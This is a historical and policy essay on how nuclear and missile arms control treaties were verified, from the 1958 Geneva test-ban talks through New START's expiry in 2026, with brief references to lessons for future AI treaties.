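Outsiders know much more about nuclear tests than about tests of AI weapons, because instruments thousands of kilometres away can record the shaking from an underground nuclear explosion. They also record earthquakes, and the difficulty of telling the two apart made a ban look hard to verify when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating one in 1958. Seismologists have since mostly solved that problem, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which states adopted in 1996, is still not in force thirty years later.

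### Explosions and earthquakes

Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how to police a test ban. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes how they agreed on ways to detect explosions in the air and the sea, which produce sound waves, radio signals or radioactive debris. With a deep underground explosion, seismic waves may be the only signal detectable from a distance.

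The experts relied mainly on "first motion" to tell explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the ground at every station first moves away from the source. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, and some stations register a push while others register a pull. The experts thought the method needed a clear signal at five or more well-placed stations, and small explosions are often too faint to produce one.

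They first aimed to detect explosions of one kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. Western scientists calculated that this would take about 650 stations, while the Soviet side proposed 100. They compromised by raising the target to five kilotons, which would require 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships. Even then, inspectors might have to visit the sites of as many as 100 unexplained events a year, look for recent tunnels and perhaps drill hundreds of feet for radioactive material.

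The scientists' governments influenced what they said. The Soviet delegates, who wanted the conference to lead to an end to testing, tended to make detection look easy, while the Western delegates stressed the difficulties. One Soviet Nobel laureate said some experimental evidence must be faulty because it conflicted with his theories. But the Soviet side eventually accepted most of the Western figures.

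The seismic estimates depended heavily on a single American underground test. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more, and the signals were only about 60% as strong as expected. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that, as a result, the experts' claims about five kilotons applied "more nearly to about 20". The president's science advisers suggested remedies, such as more seismographs at each post and unmanned stations between posts, but governments never built the network.

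### Three inspections or seven

The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), doubts about verification and domestic pressure to resume testing complicated the talks, and the moratorium ended when the Soviet Union tested again in September 1961.

Much of the bargaining was about how many on-site inspections to allow each year. According to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the United States suggested 20 in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. The Soviet Union withdrew its offer in 1961, but Khrushchev accepted inspections again in a letter to Kennedy after the Cuban missile crisis, as the Arms Control Association recounts. By February 1963 the United States wanted seven and the Soviet Union would allow two or three.

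Suppose seismologists could not explain 20 events a year on Soviet territory, and inspectors visited the sites of some of them, chosen at random. The inspectors' chance of visiting the site of at least one illegal test would be as follows.

| Illegal tests among the 20 events | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 3 | 40% | 75% |

The difference between three and seven inspections therefore mattered, but neither number came from a calculation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) calls each a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Kennedy administration officials also disagreed about how many inspections they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

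According to a SIPRI study, the Soviet government believed that attempts to verify military activities without disarmament amounted to espionage. In the simple model, more inspections raised p, the American chance of catching cheating, but also D, the Soviet loss from disclosed secrets.

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, then proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The three governments signed a treaty on those terms within a month. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspections.

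The partial test ban covered the tests that states could detect by themselves and left out those they could not, which is the best evidence in the history of the test ban that technical feasibility was a binding constraint. But the partial ban also demanded little of weapons designers, who could keep testing underground. Eisenhower's science advisers had predicted in 1958 that ending atmospheric tests alone would probably have little long-run effect on weapon development.

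### How seismologists solved most of the problem

Seismologists found better clues than first motion. Explosions produce strong P-waves, which push and pull the rock in the direction they travel. Earthquakes produce more S-waves, which shake the rock sideways, and more surface waves. If an event has strong P-waves but weak surface waves, it was probably an explosion. Depth is another clue, because nobody can bury a bomb ten kilometres down. For small events, analysts compare high-frequency P- and S-waves at stations within about 1,600 kilometres.

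By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor tests about as well as the United States had wanted in 1963. If detection had been the only obstacle, a ban on underground tests should have followed within a few years. After the Cold War, researchers compared the records of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic array, with American and Soviet lists of tests. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute, the array had recorded every test on those lists.

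Scientists also prepared for a treaty that governments were not yet ready to sign. In 1976, after a Swedish proposal, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could pool their seismic data. In the Group's first technical test, in 1984, stations mainly exchanged measurements taken from their recordings, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. A second test in 1991 added the full recordings. *GSETT 3* (1994) described the planned third test, which began in 1995, as an unprecedented global effort to collect and distribute data quickly under realistic conditions.

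Ringdal (1996) wrote that the Group was much of the reason seismic monitoring was the most developed of the technologies that treaty negotiators were then considering. Daley cites the Group as evidence that joint technical work can come before political agreement, and recommends faster exercises of the same kind for AI. The Group saved the negotiators time, but it had already been working for almost eighteen years when negotiations began.

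### The 150-kiloton dispute

In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Michael Krepon writes in *The return of nuclear testing?*, on Arms Control Wonk, that the US Senate had still not approved the treaty in the Reagan years because of arguments over Soviet cheating.

Geology explains much of this dispute. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) gives formulas that relate the magnitude m of an explosion to its yield Y in kilotons. For the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where P-waves travel efficiently,

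m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y,

and for Nevada, where they travel less well,

m = 4.05 + 0.75 log Y.

A legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have a magnitude of 6.08. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at about 510 kilotons and conclude that it was a gross violation. American analysts knew they had to correct for the difference between the sites, but they disagreed about the size of the correction.

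In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other's scientists measure the yield of an explosion at its test site. The scientists measured how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The results gave both sides a check on their seismic estimates, and the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force in 1990 with new verification rules.

Agreement followed a technical advance, but the Soviet Union first had to admit American scientists to a secret test site, and it did so only after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed its policy. *The politics of verification* (1993), an article in *Science & Global Security*, argues that inadequate verification was never the main obstacle to further limits on testing. It accuses opponents of a test ban of presenting uncertainties in American monitoring as a fatal flaw in seismology.

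### The 1996 treaty and its stations

The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994. The disarmament conference in Geneva works by consensus, so India was able to block the final text there. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to three. Bill Clinton signed the treaty for the United States (Council on Foreign Relations, *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*).

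The vote adopted the text despite India's veto, but India can still keep the treaty from entering into force, because all 44 named states with nuclear technology must ratify it first. The United States, China, Israel, Egypt and Iran have signed without ratifying. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification.

Even so, the treaty's organisation in Vienna has built most of its monitoring network. The plan provides for 321 stations, of which 170 are seismic, 80 sample the air for radioactive material, 60 detect very low-frequency sound and 11 pick up sound under water. According to the National Research Council, the organisation had certified three stations by October 2000 and 264 by February 2011.

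By then the main seismic stations alone had a 90% chance of detecting a 0.22-kiloton explosion anywhere in the world where seismic waves travel well through the rock, or a 0.56-kiloton explosion where they travel poorly. In Asia, Europe and North Africa, the threshold for rock that carries waves well was 0.09 kilotons. Closer monitoring of Novaya Zemlya, the Russian test site in the Arctic, could detect explosions of between 5 and 15 tons. These figures are for detection only. Confirming that a very small explosion was nuclear may still require radioactive gas or an inspection, but the scientists of 1958 had struggled to identify explosions of 20 kilotons.

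North Korea's nuclear tests gave the monitoring network a real trial. American intelligence estimated the yield of the first test, in 2006, at less than one kiloton and that of the second, in 2009, at a few kilotons. The National Research Council reports that monitors readily detected, located and identified both. Most estimates for the sixth test, in 2017, exceed 100 kilotons. However, North Korea announced its tests, so they provide little evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a country tried to hide.

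### Hiding a bomb in a cavity

Since 1959, much of the argument about cheating has concerned "decoupling", which means exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity. Most of the energy then compresses the air instead of cracking the surrounding rock, so the seismic waves are weaker.

The method works, at least on a small scale. In 1966 the United States exploded a 380-ton device, Sterling, in a cavity that an earlier nuclear explosion had left in Mississippi salt. The signal was about 70 times weaker than normal, equivalent to that of a 5.4-ton explosion. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded a device of 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres across. The cavity was too small for that yield, so the signal fell only by a factor of 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded it.

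Fully decoupling a one-kiloton explosion in salt requires a cavity about 25 metres in radius, or about 65,000 cubic metres in volume, roughly a kilometre down. The cheapest method is to dissolve the salt, which takes about seven times the cavity's volume in water, enough to fill some 180 Olympic swimming pools. The tester would have to pump out and dispose of the brine without anyone noticing, then keep the empty cavity from collapsing and radioactive gas from leaking. The major test sites in Russia, China, India and Pakistan lack suitable salt. Hard rock is more common, but it is harder to excavate and more likely to leak, and nobody is known to have decoupled a nuclear explosion in it.

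The more tests a country conducts, the more likely it is to be caught at least once. If it has a 90% chance of hiding any one test, it has a 73% chance of hiding all of three tests and a 35% chance of hiding all of ten.

Both sides of the treaty debate have used these facts selectively. Opponents took the factor of 70 from Sterling and warned that a 70-kiloton test could look like a one-kiloton test and escape detection. The National Research Council says this is false, both because nobody can fully decouple 70 kilotons and because the network would detect one kiloton anyway. Supporters emphasise how hard it is to build a cavity in secret. Their case is stronger, but their predictions also rely on data from very few nuclear explosions.

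For decades, American critics cited decoupling as a main reason a test ban could not be verified. Yet while the United States was still testing, it gave decoupling experiments so little priority that it funded them only at very small yields, which left little data. This low priority suggests that decoupling was not the main thing holding the government back.

### From the Senate vote to new threats of testing

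In October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Opponents argued that the United States could not verify the ban and could not keep its weapons reliable without testing.

Two expert reports later examined both objections. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) found that, with a complete monitoring network, no country could confidently hide a test above one or two kilotons. A 2012 National Research Council report concluded that a country testing secretly in Asia, Europe, North Africa or North America would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the risk of detection at 10%, even if it muffled the blast in a perfect underground cavity. It also found that the United States was better able to maintain its arsenal without testing than ever before.

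*The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Robinson, Foster and Scheber, 2012) shows that these findings did not convince the former weapons laboratory directors Paul Robinson and John Foster. The Obama administration had announced that it would seek ratification (Union of Concerned Scientists, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 2012), but the Senate never voted on the treaty again.

Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023, during the war in Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin presented the withdrawal as matching the American position, and Russia did not claim that monitoring had got worse.

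Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025. President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting tests, which they deny. According to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that American officials had used confidential talks to raise doubts about China's compliance.

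That month the United States also set off conventional explosives underground to learn how to better detect small nuclear tests. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, says the experiment imitated a decoupled test, the method China is alleged to use. The National Research Council had recommended research on decoupling in 2012. The American government is now funding it, which is some evidence that its worry about detection is sincere.

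If the treaty were in force, its members could also request an on-site inspection, subject to the approval of its executive council. The National Research Council thought that unhindered inspectors would probably find evidence of any explosion above about 0.1 kilotons if they knew roughly where to look. American ratification would not be enough to bring the treaty into force, because China and the other missing states would also have to ratify, but the United States gives them an excuse to stay out by staying out itself.

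### Who decides what is adequate?

Gallagher, who ran the US government's test ban task force in 2000 and 2001, has studied these disputes from Eisenhower to Clinton. As Daley summarises her argument, monitoring technology alone does not determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Scientists can estimate the smallest explosion their instruments will detect, how much evading them would cost and how often false alarms will occur. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and those who dislike a treaty can treat any risk as a reason to reject it.

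The test ban mostly supports Gallagher's argument. Between 1960 and 1963 the United States reduced the number of inspections it demanded from 20 to seven. Seismology had improved, but the choice of seven could not be derived from the science. By the late 1960s monitoring had reached the 1963 standard, and the United States still did not accept a complete ban. While detection was steadily improving, Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty and later withdrew its ratification, though it remains a signatory.

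But the standard rose partly because the ban became stricter, not only because politicians moved it. In 1958 the experts were designing a system to detect explosions of five kilotons, whereas the 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size, which requires better detection. The partial treaty of 1963 also shows that technical limits can determine what states agree to. This is consistent with Gallagher's argument, at least in Daley's version, that the evidence limits the range of reasonable judgments but does not determine which one to reach.

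### Tests too small to detect

The strongest argument against the treaty is that very small tests can still escape detection and may matter. In a hydronuclear test, a weapon releases less nuclear energy than the conventional explosive that sets it off. The National Research Council considers such tests "essentially impossible to detect" from a distance, and even inspectors at the site might miss them. During the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, US laboratories carried out 46 hydronuclear experiments to solve safety problems, and Eisenhower ruled that they were not weapon tests.

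Soviet scientists relied on hydronuclear experiments more heavily than American scientists did, and carried out about 90 by 1990. If Russia secretly continued them while the United States obeyed the ban, Russia might learn something that the United States could not. The National Research Council accepts that these tests could help Russia maintain or modernise its arsenal. It compares what an experienced nuclear power could gain at each yield with that country's chance of being caught.

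| Yield | Would others detect it? | What Russia or China might gain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 ton | Probably not | Safety data, checks on computer models and some simple designs |
| 1 to 100 tons | Perhaps not, depending on the place | Some low-yield weapons |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Probably, but a cavity lowers the chance | Proof tests of compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Very probably | Low-yield versions of more advanced weapons |
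| Above 10 kilotons | Yes | New strategic weapons |

The tests that would change the strategic balance are the most likely to be detected. In the simple model, suppose a state would lose 40 if it missed a series of large tests, which it has a 95% chance of detecting, and 5 from small tests, which it never detects. Its expected loss is 0.05 × 40 + 5 = 7. If it gains 10 from mutual restraint, it would sign as long as the loss from secrets revealed by inspections was less than 3. A senator who accepted the same seismic data but put the loss from small tests at 12 would vote against the treaty, because the expected loss would then be 14.

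That senator would need to explain what an enemy could do with the results. The National Research Council identified no significant advantage from tests below one ton, and nothing Russia or China could gain from evasive testing that would force the United States to test again. Critics can point out that low-yield weapons matter a great deal to allies on Russia's border. The council thought Russia could almost certainly field such weapons from old designs without new tests, so refusing to ratify does not remove the danger.

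The sceptics are right that nobody can verify a limit of zero. A limit of one kiloton would have been much easier to check, but countries without nuclear weapons had little reason to accept a ban that let the nuclear powers go on testing.

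## US-Soviet and US-Russian missile treaties: limits chosen to be checkable

Nobody can fully verify a ban on nuclear tests of every size. American and Soviet missile negotiators mostly avoided this difficulty by setting limits on things each side could count. They counted silos because they could not see the missiles inside, and later counted missiles because they could not see the warheads. This approach produced working agreements from 1972 onwards but left out some of the weapons that mattered most.

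### Rockets that looked like missiles

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed a freeze on the number and characteristics of both sides' strategic missiles and bombers. Satellites alone could not have verified it, because a factory for space rockets could also make missiles, and a space launch could serve as a missile test. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957 was an intercontinental missile, and the American Atlas missile put John Glenn into orbit in 1962. The American plan therefore called for inspectors at factories and launch sites.

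The Soviet Union refused, arguing as it had in the test ban talks that inspection without disarmament was espionage. According to a declassified history released by the NRO, the American spy satellite agency, Moscow had no objection in principle to inspections of other countries. It probably also worried that a freeze would preserve the American lead, since the United States had several times as many long-range missiles in 1964.

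By the early 1970s, missiles and space rockets had become much easier to tell apart. Both armies kept missiles in concrete silos across remote fields, while space agencies launched rockets from open pads at a few known sites. Digging a silo took months, so satellites passing over regularly could spot the work. Soviet spokesmen still called satellite spying unlawful in 1960, but Moscow dropped the objection after it began flying its own spy satellites in 1962.

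The politics had changed as well. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes a secret letter of January 1967 in which Johnson warned the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that a race in missile defences would impose "colossal costs" on both countries without making either much safer. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had also roughly caught up in land-based missiles, so a freeze would no longer lock it into inferiority. Satellites improved in the same years that a deal became more attractive, so the history of the period cannot show which change mattered more.

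### Counting silos by satellite

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One limited missile defences. The other froze launchers for five years, leaving the United States with 1,054 land-based silos and the Soviet Union with about 1,600, and set ceilings on submarine launch tubes. Each side would check the other with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, known as national technical means. Both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide what it was meant to detect. In the simple model, this arrangement raised p, the chance of catching cheating, while adding almost nothing to D, the loss from disclosed secrets, because the satellites would have taken the same pictures without a treaty.

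However, the number of silos is a poor measure of how much a country's missiles can destroy. Engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, and satellite photographs of a closed silo cannot show how many warheads are inside. During the 1970s the United States fitted 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. Without adding any launchers, it could then hit some 6,600 targets with those 1,046 missiles.

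Negotiators had foreseen this. In 1970 the United States proposed banning the testing and deployment of multiple warheads, with on-site inspections. The Soviet Union proposed banning their production and deployment, without inspections, while still allowing tests. The American proposal would have prevented the Soviet Union from testing these weapons after the United States had already done so. The Soviet proposal relied on a production ban that nobody could check from outside. Radar could track flight tests, so a test ban agreed early enough would have been fairly easy to verify. But each government proposed the terms that suited it, and the United States began deploying the weapons that June. Poor verification made a ban harder to reach, though neither side tried very hard to get one.

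SALT II, signed in 1979, dealt with the problem with a counting rule. If a country had ever tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them. The other side could observe flight tests, so it did not need to know what was inside a particular silo. Such rules could overstate how many multiple-warhead missiles a country had. At two missile fields in Ukraine, silos for single-warhead and multiple-warhead missiles looked much alike from above, and the Soviet Union agreed to count them all as holding multiple-warhead missiles.

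The US Senate never voted on SALT II. Critics complained that the Iranian revolution had deprived the United States of the listening posts it used to monitor Soviet tests, but President Carter shelved the treaty only after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. Both countries still largely kept to its limits until 1986.

| Agreement | What it counted or banned | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Silos and submarine launch tubes | Warheads, bombers, missiles in storage |
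| SALT II, 1979 | Launchers, bombers and missile types tested with multiple warheads | The actual load of each missile |
| INF, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | The nuclear warheads, which the owner could remove and keep |
| START, 1991 | Missiles, bombers and a fixed number of warheads for each type | Most bombs on bombers, stored and short-range warheads |
| New START, 2010 | Missiles, bombers and the actual warheads on each missile | Most bombs on bombers, stored and short-range warheads |

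### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 went much further than SALT by abolishing a whole class of missiles. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. A complete ban is easier to check than a ceiling because inspectors can prove a violation by finding a single missile, without knowing how many others exist.

Each side first gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and bases, with their locations and dimensions. Inspectors visited the listed sites to check the figures, watched the missiles being destroyed and came back to make sure closed bases stayed closed. They could also make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and fewer later. A team flew to an agreed city and only then named the site it wanted to see, and the hosts had to get the team there within nine hours. Much of the equipment was simple,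 such as tape measures and scales.

The hardest case was the pair of lookalikes that Fujimoto and Benz describe, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, which had a longer range. Article VI of the treaty is more precise about the likeness, allowing the Soviet Union to keep making a missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned missile. Because the missiles travelled in sealed canisters, an SS-25 canister might have concealed an SS-20.

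The treaty's first method of verification was to monitor what left the factory. Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside the gates of the missile plant at Votkinsk, west of the Urals, for 13 years. They could measure and weigh vehicles big enough to carry a banned missile, X-ray part of a canister, and have a canister opened eight times a year. Soviet inspectors did similar work outside a rocket motor plant in Utah. Stationing inspectors at the gate kept D low because they saw what came out but not how workers made it. The arrangement did not always run smoothly; in March 1990 the Soviet side sent some missiles out before the two governments had agreed on how to use the X-ray machine.

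Inspectors at the missile bases measured neutrons to tell SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. Plutonium emits neutrons continuously, and a warhead containing four kilograms of it emits several hundred thousand a second. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so their radiation differed in strength and in how it varied along the canister. In 1989 the two sides took reference readings from real missiles. An inspector could then hold a detector against a canister and compare its counts with those readings. Inspectors could tell three warheads from one this way, but learned little about how the warheads were built.

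### Why Moscow let inspectors in

Moscow had resisted inspections of this kind for decades, and the equipment does little to explain why it accepted them. Tape measures and scales were available in 1964. The X-ray machine and the neutron procedure were more advanced, but the two sides finished working out how to use them only after signing the treaty.

The evidence that a change of leadership shifted Soviet policy is much stronger. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985. In January 1986 he publicly accepted on-site inspection as part of a plan to abolish nuclear weapons. That summer he let American scientists set up seismometers near the Soviet nuclear test site, and in September his government agreed in Stockholm that host states could not refuse inspections of military exercises. Missiles, nuclear tests and tank manoeuvres have little technology in common, so no new sensor could have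 changed Soviet policy on all of them within two years.

Gorbachev also had more to gain from a missile treaty than his predecessors had in the 1970s. From late 1983 the United States stationed Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union within minutes. Supporters of the deployment argue that it forced Moscow to bargain, and the fact that the treaty removed those missiles gives their argument some support. But the Soviet delegation first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and the deployment does not explain why Moscow accepted inspectors at military exercises.

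The treaty's central idea, eliminating these missiles altogether, was American, although some of its sponsors may not have expected to see it adopted. The Pentagon official Richard Perle urged it on President Reagan in 1981. Perkovich cites the proposal as a case of a hawkish administration that needed to appear interested in arms control to win money for new weapons. Gorbachev surprised the administration by agreeing six years later.

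For years, American officials could demand the right to search suspicious sites almost anywhere, confident that Moscow would refuse. But once the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspection, US intelligence agencies and arms companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their own buildings, and the United States dropped the demand in August 1987. Both sides therefore had a disclosure problem, which they solved with narrower inspections that exposed less.

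### START and New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the US and Soviet presidents signed in July 1991, extended inspections to long-range missiles and set a ceiling of 6,000 warheads. It assigned each missile type a number of warheads so that inspectors would not have to look inside every missile. A Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, however many it carried. The treaty counted bombers more leniently, partly because they are slow and so less suited to a surprise attack. A B-2 loaded with 16 nuclear bombs counted as one warhead.

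New START, in force from February 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. For missiles, it counted the warheads actually loaded instead of using an assigned number. The two militaries exchanged full lists every six months and gave each missile and bomber an identifying number. On arriving at a base, inspectors received a list of how many warheads each missile there carried, and picked one missile. The hosts removed its nose section, covered the warheads and let the inspectors count the shapes. If the hosts said a covered object was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

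Each side could make ten such visits a year, which gave it a good chance of catching violations large enough to matter. Suppose Russia had 400 missiles and had secretly added warheads to 40 of them. Ten random inspections would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 40, and three years of inspections about 96%. If Russia had cheated on only four missiles, the chance would be about 10% a year, but four missiles would hardly have changed the balance.

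Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no known major failure in the INF, START and New START verification systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. That is encouraging, though undetected cheating would not appear in the record. Baker also observes that strong systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the superpowers inspected medium-range missiles before they risked inspecting the long-range ones on which their security depended. He argues that governments could likewise begin with limited, even incomplete, checks on AI hardware and expand them if the political will appears.

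The INF Treaty collapsed even though the United States detected Russia's violation of it. Treaty inspections ended in 2001, as planned. Russia later developed a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, using an exception that allowed long-range tests from fixed launchers for missiles not meant for use on land. According to American intelligence, Russia tested it at long range from a fixed launcher and at short range from a mobile one. Each test looked permissible, but together they showed that the missile was mobile and had a forbidden range. The United States worked this out without inspectors and accused Russia publicly in 2014, but it found no way to reverse the violation and left the treaty in 2019.

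### Is it really a warhead?

All these treaties limited missiles, bombers or what was mounted on them. None required proof that an object in a storage bunker was a genuine nuclear warhead, although both countries keep thousands of warheads in storage. A treaty that reduced whole stockpiles would need such proof, because otherwise a state could hand over convincing dummies for destruction and keep the real weapons.

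Measuring a warhead's radiation carefully enough to identify it may also reveal how it works. In a 1967 American exercise, inspectors judged weapons more accurately when they had more access, but that access exposed classified information. In 1989 American scientists held a detector over a warhead on a Soviet cruiser in the Black Sea. They confirmed that the warhead was nuclear, but their readings also contained information about its materials.

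An information barrier is meant to solve this. A sealed computer takes the detailed measurements, checks a few agreed properties and shows only a green or a red light. It might check whether the object contains more than a certain mass of plutonium and whether that plutonium is weapons-grade. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002, and American laboratories demonstrated one to Russian visitors in 2000. The devices could take the measurements without displaying them. But a lump of plutonium of the right mass would also turn the light green. Both sides also have to trust the sealed computer, just as they would have to trust Gubrud and Altmann's recorders.

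In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to do without the computer. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof from cryptography, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Their inspector compares a warhead with a reference that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps one taken from a missile chosen at random. A beam of neutrons passes through the object into a bank of detectors. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with exactly the count that a genuine warhead would leave missing from an agreed total. With invented numbers and a total of 1,000:

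| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly loaded by the host | 700 | 300 | 550 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 300 | 700 | 450 |
| Total the inspector sees | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added by a fake | 300 | 900 | 450 |
| Total the inspector sees | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |

If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees the same total everywhere and learns nothing about its shape. Real counts fluctuate by about the square root of the total, here 32, so the 1,200 would stand out. The host could try to cheat by loading one set of detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspector decides at random which set to use on the reference and which on the other object. A host that cheats has an even chance of escaping detection each time, and less than one chance in 1,000 of escaping it ten times in a row.

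In laboratory experiments, researchers at Princeton used the method in 2016 to tell apart arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes, and a group at MIT tested a related method on mock warhead components in 2018. Both experiments worked, but neither used a real weapon. Inspectors would still need a reference warhead they could trust and a host willing to bring it into a room with foreign equipment.

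Immature technology only partly explains why no treaty uses these methods. In 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to seek a treaty covering the destruction of warheads, but full negotiations never began, so for years nobody had a practical use for the devices. Verification did become an obstacle in October 2020, when Russia offered to freeze its entire stockpile for a year if the United States did the same. The United States wanted the freeze verified, and the two sides never agreed on how to do it.

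### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2022 Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023, a year into the war in Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. The next month a senior Russian diplomat said Russia had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Both countries said they would still respect the treaty's numerical limits.

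New START expired on 5 February 2026. Its text did not allow a further extension, but Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to its limits informally for another year. Trump at first called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026).

Neither government blamed the verification methods. *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) attributes the suspension mainly to the Biden administration's "extremely hostile policy" and to American missile defences. The US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno said the inspections and data exchanges had provided some verification. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, he complained that the treaty did not cover Chinese weapons, Russia's thousands of short-range warheads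 or two new Russian weapons: a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear torpedo. He said an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legal.

Politics ended New START. The inspections had worked for nine years, and Russia refused to resume them for reasons unrelated to their quality. One could still argue that verification had failed, since nobody had inspected a missile for almost six years and Putin's offer did not include inspectors. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Calls for Arms Treaty With Russia as New START Expires* (2026) quotes Trump calling the treaty "grossly violated". But if the lack of inspections had been Washington's main objection, it could have answered Putin by asking for them back.

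Little has replaced it. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said in February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. By August there was no dialogue, and Moscow saw no point in further proposals, according to a source quoted in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In October, Balzer argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026) that the United States would be right to put more warheads on its missiles.

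On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). It also gave no timetable, and Putin acknowledged that nobody would have to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia first make deep cuts, which may or may not signal a change.

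China currently has the least to gain from limits. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. Equal ceilings near today's American level would not constrain China, and a freeze would leave it far behind, as Johnson's proposed freeze would have left the Soviet Union in 1964. China may also have more to lose from data exchanges, because a small force depends more on enemies not knowing where it is.

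The successor that the United States says it wants would be harder to verify than New START. DiNanno asked for a treaty that takes into account all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones. Many of the aircraft and missiles that deliver short-range nuclear weapons also carry conventional ones, so counting launchers would not reveal the number of warheads. Perkovich cites this as one reason earlier attempts to limit short-range weapons failed. If Russia and the United States agreed in principle to limit every warhead, inspectors would have to confirm what was in the storage bunkers, and the methods for doing so have been used only in laboratories and demonstrations.

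## Chemical and biological weapons: two dual-use technologies, one inspected

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires countries to prove what is in their chemical weapons stores, which no treaty has yet required for nuclear storage bunkers. Its inspectors also visit civilian factories. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, although both treaties deal with dual-use technology. Phosgene, a choking gas used in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics, and a fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax.

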